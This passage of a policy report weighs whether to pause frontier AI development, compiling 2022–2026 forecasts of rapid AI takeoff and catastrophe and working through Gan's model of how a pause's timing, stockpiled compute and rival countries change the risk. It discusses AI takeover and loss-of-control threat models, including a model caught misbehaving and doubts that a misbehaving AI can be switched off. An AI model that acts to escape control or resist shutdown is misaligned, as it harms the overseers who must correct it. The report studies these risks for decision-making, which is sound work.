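On 27 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their forecasts for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives it a probability of about 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

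Kokotajlo reaches that figure in two steps. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that once it happens, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot. Because the two probabilities multiply, their product exceeds 50% only if both are well above 50%. If the chance that automation comes early enough is 75%, for example, the chance of a large acceleration afterwards has to be more than two-thirds.

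In the conversation itself, Erdil put the probability of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years at 10–20%. In this scenario, the software feedback loop runs for a long time on a fixed stock of chips and data before it fizzles out. Erdil said this would produce something like ten years of progress in six months, and thinks the evidence is too thin to assign it a high probability.

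In 2025, the research group Forethought estimated that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. The estimates come from a simulation, but its inputs, such as how quickly returns to research diminish, are largely the researchers' judgments.

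These estimates suggest that Kokotajlo and Erdil may disagree partly about how large an explosion has to be to count. Someone who thought full automation of AI research was 75% likely within three years would get 45% for the smaller explosion and 15% for the larger from Forethought's figures, and 15% is in the middle of Erdil's range. Erdil also has doubts about timing, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

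Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a higher probability over a shorter period. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence here means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He was speaking as a private citizen and did not derive the figure from a model.

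Christiano's forecast and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2028 are the most useful for deciding on a pause of about a year beginning now, because they cover roughly that period. Erdil's has to be converted to a one-year figure. If the chance of an explosion were the same every year, 20% before 2029 would mean about 10% in the first year, and 10–20% over three years would mean 3–7%. If the chance rises over time, the first-year figure would be lower. For a one-year pause, the estimates of p differ by a factor of three to ten, which is a wider disagreement than Patel's summary suggests.

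Patel's view also changed. Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, but gives no probability for either date.

The argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs less of that ability than mathematics does. A company wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and many well-defined experiments, combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, may be enough to find out. The weak point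 is the comparison between checking a proof and checking an experiment, because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while a training experiment uses scarce chips and its results at a small scale may not hold at a large one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if none had appeared by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. Croxton (2026), in *"I was seriously wrong"*, reported on 19 November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

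The forecasts that moved in the same fortnight are not independent confirmation of each other, because they had a common cause. Mowshowitz describes both the AI Futures Project's update and Christiano's new predictions as reactions to METR's report, and Patel cites it too. If METR overestimated how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research, several of these numbers are too high. Mowshowitz thinks people more typically respond too late to evidence. The companies had been publishing similar evidence for months, and Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their forecasts then.

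### The figures by event and date

The table gives each published figure and the date of the forecast. "Judgment" means the forecasters did not derive their number from a published model.

| Event | By when | Forecasters and date | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2030 | Tournament, October 2022 | 1% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | Judgment |
| The same | 2050 | Tournament, October 2022 | 20.5%, 45.5% | Judgment |
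| AGI, in Samotsvety's sense | 2030 | Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | Judgment |
| Weak AGI | 2028 | Metaculus, October 2022 | 50% | Combined judgments |
| Strong AGI | 2040 | Metaculus, October 2022 | 50% | Combined judgments |
| Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2039 | Panel experts, spring 2026 | about 20%, from two medians | Judgment |
| The same | 2050 | Panel experts, spring 2026 | about 40%, from two medians | Judgment |
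| AI's impact matches the rise of humans | 2040 | Panel, spring 2026 | 11% (experts), 8.5% (superforecasters) | Judgment |
| Panelists choose "rapid progress" | End of 2030 | Panel experts, 2025 | 23% of votes, not a probability | Judgment |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year | 2100 | Tournament, October 2022 | 2.75% (superforecasters), 19% (experts) | Judgment |
| AI progress three times as fast | 2029 | METR pilot study, 2025 | about 8% (superforecasters), about 20% (experts) | Judgment |
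| More than three years of AI progress in under one | After AI automates AI research | Forethought, 2025 | about 60% | Simulation and judgment |
| More than ten years of AI progress in under one | After AI automates AI research | Forethought, 2025 | about 20% | Simulation and judgment |
| Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | November 2027 | Christiano, November 2026 | about 33% | Judgment |
| Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "likely" | Models and judgment |
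| The same | End of 2027 | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | somewhat under 50% | Judgment |
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% | Models and judgment |
| Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Sentinel, November 2026 | central date only | Judgment |
| Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any expert | End of 2028 | Erdil, November 2026 | about 20% | Judgment |
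| The same | End of 2028 | Kokotajlo, November 2026 | above 50% | Models and judgment |
| Software-only singularity | November 2029 | Erdil, November 2026 | 10–20% | Judgment |
| AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | Patel, November 2026 | expected, no number | Judgment |

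## From the probability of takeoff to the probability of avoidable catastrophe

Few published takeoff figures can be used directly as p in the rule p > C/(q·e·L). Some cover the wrong years, and others may already account for a possible slowdown. Even when a figure fits, the rule also requires q and e, and estimates of these usually come from different people answering different questions.

### Matching the dates

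In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 20% chance of a tenfold technological speed-up assumes that HLMI has arrived. The first conversion multiplies this by the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which gives 2%.

The 2% is rough because it is the product of the median answers from two groups of people. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 0%, 10% and 50%, and the chance of a speed-up after it at 5%, 20% and 60%. The medians are 10% and 20%, as in the survey. If each researcher multiplied their own two numbers, the median of the three products could range from 0.5% to 6%, and the average from 1.5% to 10.7%, depending on who gave which answers. The average is highest if the people who expect HLMI soon also expect it to set off a takeoff. That seems likely, since a belief that AI will soon automate AI research supports both answers.

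The forecast is also out of date, because most of the time to the end of 2027 has passed without HLMI. If the 10% was spread evenly over the four years from 2024, about 2.6% was left for 2027, and multiplying by 20% gives a 0.5% chance of takeoff. Taken literally, this would mean that a takeoff became less likely during three years in which AI got much better at research. Researchers asked today would almost certainly not say that, because they would draw on what people have learned since, and rescaling the old forecast leaves that out.

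The effect of the pause also determines which years p should cover. If a one-year pause starting now only postponed events, a takeoff due in 2029 would happen in 2030 and be just as dangerous. If researchers used the year to learn how to control AI, the pause would also make later takeoffs safer. The period for p should therefore be longer when e includes lasting safety knowledge, and e should be an average over all the takeoffs in that period. Combining a ten-year p with an e that applies only to a takeoff next year would overstate the case for pausing.

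### Forecasts that already count on a slowdown

The threshold applies to the probability of a takeoff if nobody pauses. An ordinary forecast also takes into account what governments will do.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their action, it would have come in 2030. Someone certain of this scenario would put the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at zero, but at 100% if nobody slowed down. The second probability is the one that matters for deciding whether to slow down.

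A less extreme forecaster might see a 40% chance of takeoff if nobody pauses, a 5% chance if governments do, and a 30% chance that governments will. Their overall forecast is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%, or 29.5%. If the threshold for pausing were 35%, the overall forecast would fall below it, but the correct figure, the 40% chance without a pause, would exceed it. The gap between these two figures grows as a pause becomes more likely. If the chance of a government pause rose to 80%, the overall forecast would drop to 12%, although the chance of takeoff without a pause would still be 40%. An official should not read the 12% as a reason not to pause, since it is that low only because the forecaster expects a pause.

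Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project both assumed no deliberate slowdown in their November forecasts, so no correction is needed. Readers of a Metaculus date have to guess how much slowing the forecasters assumed. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked for HLMI dates assuming that science "continues without major negative disruption". A compulsory pause would probably count as a disruption, so the answers should be close to the no-pause case. But respondents also had to exclude wars and economic collapses that might delay AI without anyone choosing to pause, which makes the probabilities slightly too high.

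### Published probabilities of catastrophe

Almost nobody publishes an estimate of q. Surveys usually ask for the probability of extinction or loss of control, whether or not a rapid takeoff comes first. The table gives the main results.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
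| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI turns out "extremely bad" in the long run, assuming it exists | 5% | 9% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

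The researchers' answers are inconsistent. An inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet it drew the higher median. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave the worst an average of only 9%, although that question assumed HLMI would exist. Perhaps some respondents don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or seeing the good outcomes listed led them to assign less probability to the bad one. Differences of five percentage points between such results are probably due to wording.

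The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Expected loss is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so a government that gives every researcher's opinion equal weight should use the mean. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher would choose.

The February 2026 figures are more recent than the researchers', but they come from 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk. People who think the danger is negligible rarely attend such meetings. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question also covered nuclear war and pandemics, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself.

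Individual estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research had collected his statement and others from current and former laboratory staff who wanted to warn the public.

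Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 2.93 on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and the ten or so safety researchers averaged 1.29. This is close to a disagreement about q, because someone who believes an AI can always be turned off can expect a very fast takeoff and still not fear it. The least worried experts also knew least about safety research. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

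### From the probability of catastrophe to q

A catastrophe can follow a rapid takeoff or come about in some other way, such as a slow loss of control over decades. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore at least p·q, and it follows that

q ≤ (probability of catastrophe)/(probability of takeoff).

Someone who assigns a 5% probability to catastrophe and 20% to takeoff can set q no higher than 25%. If they think half of the catastrophe risk comes from slower routes, their q is 12.5%.

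The limit on q holds only if both probabilities come from the same person and cover the same period. The 5% and 20% are medians from the 2023 survey, and it's possible that no respondent gave both. Researchers who gave takeoff 20% could have given catastrophe 15%, which would allow a q as high as 75%. The 20% is also conditional on HLMI existing, while the 5% isn't. Someone who accepts both figures but gives HLMI only an even chance of ever arriving has an overall takeoff probability of 10%, which raises the limit on q to 50%. Dividing the 5% by the 2% calculated for HLMI by 2027 gives 250%, which is meaningless because the 5% has no end date and the 2% covers only a few years.

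The same inequality can show whether someone's views are consistent. A person who thinks takeoff is 50% likely and q is 75% must put the probability of catastrophe at 37.5% or higher. If they put it at 10%, they have to change at least one of the three numbers.

The highest figure for q in wide use, 75%, comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example of a monthly limit on risk. The group said it was highly uncertain and chose the number "for the sake of example". Gan, whose economic model uses the figure, notes that others put the danger lower. Samotsvety, for example, gave a 25% chance in 2022 of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, but that is not an estimate of q because it doesn't assume that a takeoff happens.

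The value of q also depends on what people do during the takeoff. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious plan and 75% when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. For the pause decision, q should reflect the effort that companies and governments would make without a pause, which may be well above the effort in the 75% case.

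### How much danger an early pause removes

In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation cuts the risk from 75% to around 40%. That removes 35 of the 75 percentage points, so e is about 0.47. The 40% is for the group's proposed limit on each company's risk, not for a pause. Gan turned it into an estimate for a pause by assuming that a 12-month halt at the start of the takeoff would reduce the risk by the same amount. The 0.47 is therefore an input to Gan's model, which shows how e changes with the timing of a pause and with what companies do during it.

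The model covers the group's 18-month takeoff, which starts once AI fully automates coding. The company's computing power doubles every six months. The company uses half of it to develop stronger models, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has occurred yet. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the effect of the pause. A 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and 40% to 0.511.

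Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. The year-long pause adds 0.018 to the total because the first model is in use for longer, so the year's research has to cut the remaining 1.386 to 0.493. Each month of research must therefore remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which compounds to 64% over the year. That rate may be optimistic, since 57% of researchers in the 2023 survey rated making AI pursue the right goals as harder than other problems in the field.

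The arithmetic also makes e larger when the danger is smaller. Suppose a pause reduces the total hazard by 63%, whatever a person's q. Someone who starts at 75% ends at 40%, so their e is 0.47. Someone who starts at 25% ends at 10%, which makes e 0.60, and at 5% it is about 0.63. When a catastrophe is very likely, e is lower because the remaining hazard would often be enough to cause one anyway. People who reject the 75% should therefore not simply combine their own q with 0.47.

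How companies use their computing power matters more. If they move all the compute they had used for stronger models into safety research, they learn 2.16 times as fast, and a year's pause at the start reduces the risk from 75% to 15%. If they use all their compute to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, they learn half as fast as usual. The table shows 12-month pauses in the model, with e calculated from the change in risk.

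| When the pause starts and what happens during it | Risk of catastrophe | e |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | – |
| Month 0, usual safety research (Gan's assumption) | 40% | 0.47 |
| Month 0, development compute moves to safety research | 15% | 0.80 |
| Month 10, all compute serves customers | 63% | 0.16 |
| Month 17, usual safety research | 90% | −0.20 |
| Month 0, safety research achieves nothing | 70% | 0.06 |
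| Month 15, safety research achieves nothing | 83% | −0.10 |

The figure for month 17 is calculated from Gan's formula, which assumes that development resumes at its old pace after the pause. In the rows where safety research achieves nothing, the company instead resumes with all the computing power it has accumulated.

If safety research were only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, an early pause with extra safety research would cut the risk by about 21 percentage points, so e would be 0.28. The pause would still help, but the probability of takeoff needed to justify it would be more than twice as high as under Gan's central assumption.

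### Why a late pause can raise the risk

The latest model stays in use during a pause. Early in the takeoff, that model is nearly harmless, and almost all of the danger comes from later development, which new safety knowledge can make safer. Late in the takeoff, the model is itself dangerous, and little development remains to be made safer.

Three quarters of the danger in Gan's model comes in the last three months. By month 17, running the current model for another month adds about 0.18 to the total hazard, equivalent to a 17% chance of catastrophe, while a month of ordinary safety research removes only about 0.06 from future hazard. A pause that starts then therefore increases the total hazard, and a longer pause increases it more. With the usual amount of safety research, pausing starts to do more harm than good just before month 16.

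The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Part of the disagreement is about how that research works. In the main case, Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally useful at any stage and that its lessons fully carry over to stronger models. An immediate pause was still best when Gan made the research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and nearly best when half of what researchers learned early became useless later. Waiting only helped much when both were true. The best starting date was then month 9, which gave a risk of 27% instead of 30% with an immediate pause.

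The other difference is what a pause includes. If the company catches a model misbehaving, the AI Futures Project wants it to withdraw the model and wait until it has good safeguards. A pause that took dangerous models out of use would avoid most of the harm from a late pause in Gan's model. It would also be more disruptive, because customers would lose services they relied on. Anyone who proposes a late pause should therefore say whether the latest models stay in use.

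### Stockpiled compute and rivals

Chip factories and data centres would keep adding computing power during a pause. In Gan's model, this growth means that a pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if researchers learn nothing. The company resumes with more compute, gets through the dangerous later stages faster, and so spends less time running dangerous models. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after about month 13.

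This depends on the questionable assumption that each step up in capability is equally dangerous however quickly the company takes it. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress made gradually, the stored compute adds risk, and e could be negative even for an early pause. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last for years. A large stock of unused compute could produce a very fast takeoff when such an agreement ended.

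A rival could also make e negative, as David Sacks argued. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and never slows down. If both race, the probability of a catastrophe caused by either is 80%. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and moves its development compute into safety research, the probability falls to 29%, so e is about 0.64. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27%.

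The rival gains less than Sacks would expect because most of its early progress, 81% in the model, comes from copying the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so the rival takes a year to close a six-month gap and then overtakes. A rival that relied on its own research to keep pace would catch up in only six months. The AI Futures Project also estimates a year for China, but Gan set the model's inputs to match that estimate, so the two are not independent.

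Some other ways of slowing down increase the risk when the rival keeps racing. A monthly cap on risk raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research raises it to 87%. Both rules make the leader's own development safer, but they slow it mostly near the end, which gives the rival time to catch up while both sides have very dangerous systems. As substitutes for a pause, the rules would have an e of about −0.21 and −0.09, respectively.

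American companies cannot reliably protect their models from theft by foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China might soon steal the same capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would.

Computing power stockpiled during a joint pause would help a country that cheats catch up faster. If the weaker country secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which would still be paused. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader would have to detect cheating and respond.

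The results with a rival also assume that the first country to complete its takeoff makes both safe, for instance by using its AI to defend against the other's. On that assumption, a 24-month joint pause reduces the probability of catastrophe to 7%. If each country's development instead remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the same pause leaves the probability at 79%.

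## Whether the published probabilities exceed the thresholds

Only some of the published probabilities exceed the thresholds. The result depends less on whether the chance of a takeoff is 20% or 50% than on how much would be lost by pausing and how much danger a pause would remove. The comparison below is this report's own calculation, which combines inputs that different people published for different purposes. None of them endorsed the combination.

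### A grid of thresholds

The grid shows the threshold p\* = C/(q·e·L) for three cost ratios and three values of q·e, which is how much a pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe if a takeoff were coming. Each cell also gives the better choice for someone who puts the chance of a takeoff at 20% or 50%.

| Cost of the pause (C/L) | q·e = 0.01 | q·e = 0.05 | q·e = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10%: pause at both | 2%: pause at both | 0.3%: pause at both |
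| 1% | 100%: continue at both | 20%: pause at 50%, break even at 20% | 2.9%: pause at both |
| 10% | 1,000%: continue at both | 200%: continue at both | 29%: pause at 50%, continue at 20% |

A credence of 20% exceeds four of the nine thresholds and a credence of 50% exceeds six, so moving from one to the other changes the choice in only two cells. In three cells, pausing is not the better choice at any credence. The choice depends more on the cost ratio, since at a credence of 20%, pausing is better in all three cells of the top row and in none of the bottom row.

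The right-hand column matches the AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. The middle column fits a takeoff with a 20% chance of catastrophe and a pause that removes a quarter of that risk. It also fits Gan's model when the risk starts at 75% and an early pause removes only about five points because safety researchers learn nothing during it. The left-hand column fits the view of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from a takeoff at 5% and expects a pause to remove a fifth of that risk.

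Jones's figure of about $10 million for preventing one American death gives a sense of scale for the rows. If only people alive today count, a pause with a C/L of 0.1% costs each of them $10,000, or a quarter of a year's consumption. At 1% the cost is two and a half years' consumption, and at 10% it is twenty-five years'. A one-year halt in training frontier models could hardly destroy that much output. If it cost each person 1% of a year's consumption, C/L would be 0.004% and the three thresholds would be 0.4%, 0.08% and 0.01%. Almost every published takeoff probability exceeds all three.

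The lower rows therefore make sense only for someone who counts more than lost output, most plausibly the delay to the cures and longer lives that a good takeoff would bring. That delay is a cost only if a takeoff is coming, so including it requires the formula with two costs. Suppose, as in Bostrom's analysis, that one in 40 people alive today dies each year, and that a good takeoff would save them. A one-year pause then costs 2.5% of L multiplied by the chance that the takeoff goes well. If q is 0.05, this cost is 2.4% of L, more than the 1% that the pause saves in the left-hand column, so continuing is better at every credence, even in the top row. In the middle column, with q at 0.2, the top threshold rises only from 2% to 3%, and in the right-hand column it hardly changes.

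A person who thinks a rapid takeoff would be fairly safe, and who cares mainly about people now alive, has a good reason to oppose a pause however likely forecasters think such a takeoff is. Someone who thinks it would be very dangerous can ignore the benefits a pause would delay, because most of the lives those benefits might save would be lost anyway.

### Where the forecasts fall

The next table compares published forecasts with the middle row of the grid, where the pause costs 1% of the loss. The forecasts cover different events and periods. The METR pilot's figures run to 2029, so a one-year pause starting now would affect only part of that probability.

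| Forecast | Credence | q·e = 0.01 (threshold 100%) | q·e = 0.05 (threshold 20%) | q·e = 0.35 (threshold 2.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, HLMI by 2027 followed by a tenfold speed-up | 2% | continue | continue | continue |
| Erdil, explosion within a year, converted from longer periods | 3–10% | continue | continue | pause |
| METR pilot, superforecasters, AI progress three times as fast | 8% | continue | continue | pause |
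| METR pilot, experts, the same | 20% | continue | break even | pause |
| Christiano, superintelligence within a year | 33% | continue | pause | pause |
| AI Futures Project, AI beats top experts before 2028 | 35–65% | continue | pause | pause |

Christiano's and Erdil's forecasts lead to opposite choices only in the middle column. Both justify a pause that would cut the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points, and neither justifies one that would cut it by one point. Someone who thinks rapid takeoff is less likely can still have the stronger case for a pause. For example, someone who accepts Erdil's 3–10% and the AI Futures Project's view of the danger should favour a pause, while someone who accepts Christiano's 33% but thinks takeoffs are fairly safe, with q·e at 0.01, should oppose it.

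The AI Futures Project is the only group in the table that has also published a figure for q, and e comes from Gan's reading of the group's example. With a credence of 35–65% and a q·e of 0.35, a pause is worth up to 12–23% of the loss from a catastrophe. That would justify a pause in every row of the grid, and even if the estimate were ten times too high, it would still favour a pause that cost 1% of that loss. But the 75% in the group's example is an illustration, so the result follows from the group's assumptions and is not evidence for them.

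Some people give only a probability of extinction, which already includes q, so the threshold for their estimates is C/(e·L). Tom's Hardware's September 2026 article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. In The Jerusalem Post, Neel Nanda gave a probability of at least 10% for extinction, with no date. If C is 1% of L and a pause removes a quarter of the danger, the threshold is 4%, and both estimates exceed it. If C is 10% of L, the threshold is 40%, and an estimate of 10% falls far short. These comparisons are biased towards pausing, because part of each estimate may refer to a slow loss of control or to a takeoff long after the pause has ended.

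Published credences for the next year or two run from about 3% to 65%, a factor of about 20. The values of q·e in the grid vary by a factor of 35, and some of Gan's scenarios give negative values. The cost ratio varies by a factor of 100 in the grid, and by more if lost output is the only cost. Most of the disagreement about pausing could remain even if everyone agreed on when a takeoff will happen.

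### Combining forecasts that disagree

A government that wants a single probability has to combine several, and there are three common ways to do it. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters. The median is the middle probability when they are listed in order. The geometric mean of odds uses the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. It is the nth root of the product of n forecasters' odds, converted back into a probability.

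If three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 5%, the geometric mean of odds gives 8.5% and the mean is 22%. Changing the lowest forecast from 1% to 0.001% leaves the median at 5% and the mean at about 22%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds to 0.9%. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. In the 2022 tournament, seven people gave exactly zero for extinction caused by AI, and the middle 90% of the other answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

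The choice of pooling method matters less for forecasts of takeoff itself. For an intelligence explosion before 2029, pooling Erdil's 20% with 50% for Kokotajlo gives 35% with the mean and 33% with the geometric mean of odds.

The choice between the median and the mean matters a lot for extinction. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16%. If the harm from a pause equals 2.5% of the loss from such an outcome, and the pause removes a quarter of the danger, the threshold is a probability of 10%. The median is below that threshold and the mean is above it, though both summarize the same answers. Taking a majority vote on whether the probability exceeds 10% does not help much, since it amounts to using the median. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers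 gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question, so the vote could go either way.

#### Arguments for each method

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean with an example of two experts who give an event a 1% and a 10% chance. The person asking them knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The mean is therefore the right choice for a decision-maker who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which.

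*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, with exceptions. This method has often been more accurate than simple averaging on past questions. It suits forecasters who each have different evidence about the same event. Extinction forecasts seem to reflect rival interpretations instead, because the optimists and pessimists have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how much weight they deserve.

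Careless answers can distort the mean. A respondent who writes 50% to mean "I have no idea" raises it as much as one who has thought hard and believes 50%. If a tenth of the researchers had written 50% in that way and would have said 5% on reflection, correcting their answers would lower the mean from 16.2% to 11.7%, still slightly above the 10% threshold.

Averaging also hides which beliefs go together. Suppose one group gives takeoff a 50% chance, with a q of 0.75 and an e of 0.47, while another gives it 5%, with a q of 0.05 and an e of 0.25. The first group thinks a pause would avert 17.6% of L on average, and the second 0.06%. If the groups are equally likely to be right, the pause would avert 8.8% of L on average. Averaging each input first gives 27.5%, 0.40 and 0.36, which multiply to only 4%. If the pause itself would do harm equal to 5% of L, the first calculation favors pausing and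 the second does not. The first is correct, because nobody holds the averaged views, but it requires each person's estimates of all three inputs, which surveys that ask different people about p, q and e do not provide.

Some researchers would give more weight to forecasters who understand their opponents' views. Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the 2022 tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who did it worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Relying on the best predictors would put the combined probability far below a 10% threshold.

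This is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone whose view is close to the average can predict other people's answers by assuming that they agree, while someone with an unusual view has to work out what the majority thinks. Most participants gave low probabilities, so the test favoured those who did. The test shows that the most worried forecasters overestimated how many others shared their worry, but not that they were wrong about the danger.

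### What the track records show

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI capabilities than overestimated them. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Advances that the leaders predicted would take six months typically took six to 18 months.

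Todd's examples come partly from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. Most panelists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that point in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The largest error was in mathematics, where more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

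Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

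Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. The forecast for simple computer tasks was 60%, and AI scored 72.6%. The forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario, in which takeoff happens during 2027, with what had happened so far. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff in their scenario would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

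#### Correcting for past errors

Experts gave the results that occurred about three times the odds that superforecasters did, so multiplying the superforecasters' odds by three roughly brings them level with the experts. This correction raises their 8% chance of a tripling in the pace of AI progress to 21%, almost exactly what the experts in the same study said. In the grid, 21% exceeds the 10% threshold in the top row and narrowly exceeds the 20% threshold in the middle, while 8% exceeds neither. The same correction raises 20% to 43% and 2% to 6%.

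This correction should apply only to older forecasts. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that his forecasts became more accurate once he stopped averaging the faster and slower trends, as he had often done. The forecasts published in November 2026 already reflect the surprises of the past two years, so raising them again would count the same evidence twice. Lowering the AI Futures Project's forecasts would also count evidence twice, because the project already uses its grading of the 2027 scenario as one of its forecasting methods.

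Forecasters' record of underestimating benchmark scores may also be weak evidence about takeoff. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, numbers of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A takeoff depends partly on computing power, so correcting for these errors could mean lowering forecasts for chips while raising them for benchmarks. In the 2022 tournament, participants expected cheap hydrogen and carbon capture much sooner than they came. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment so far, which matters if takeoff is defined by economic growth.

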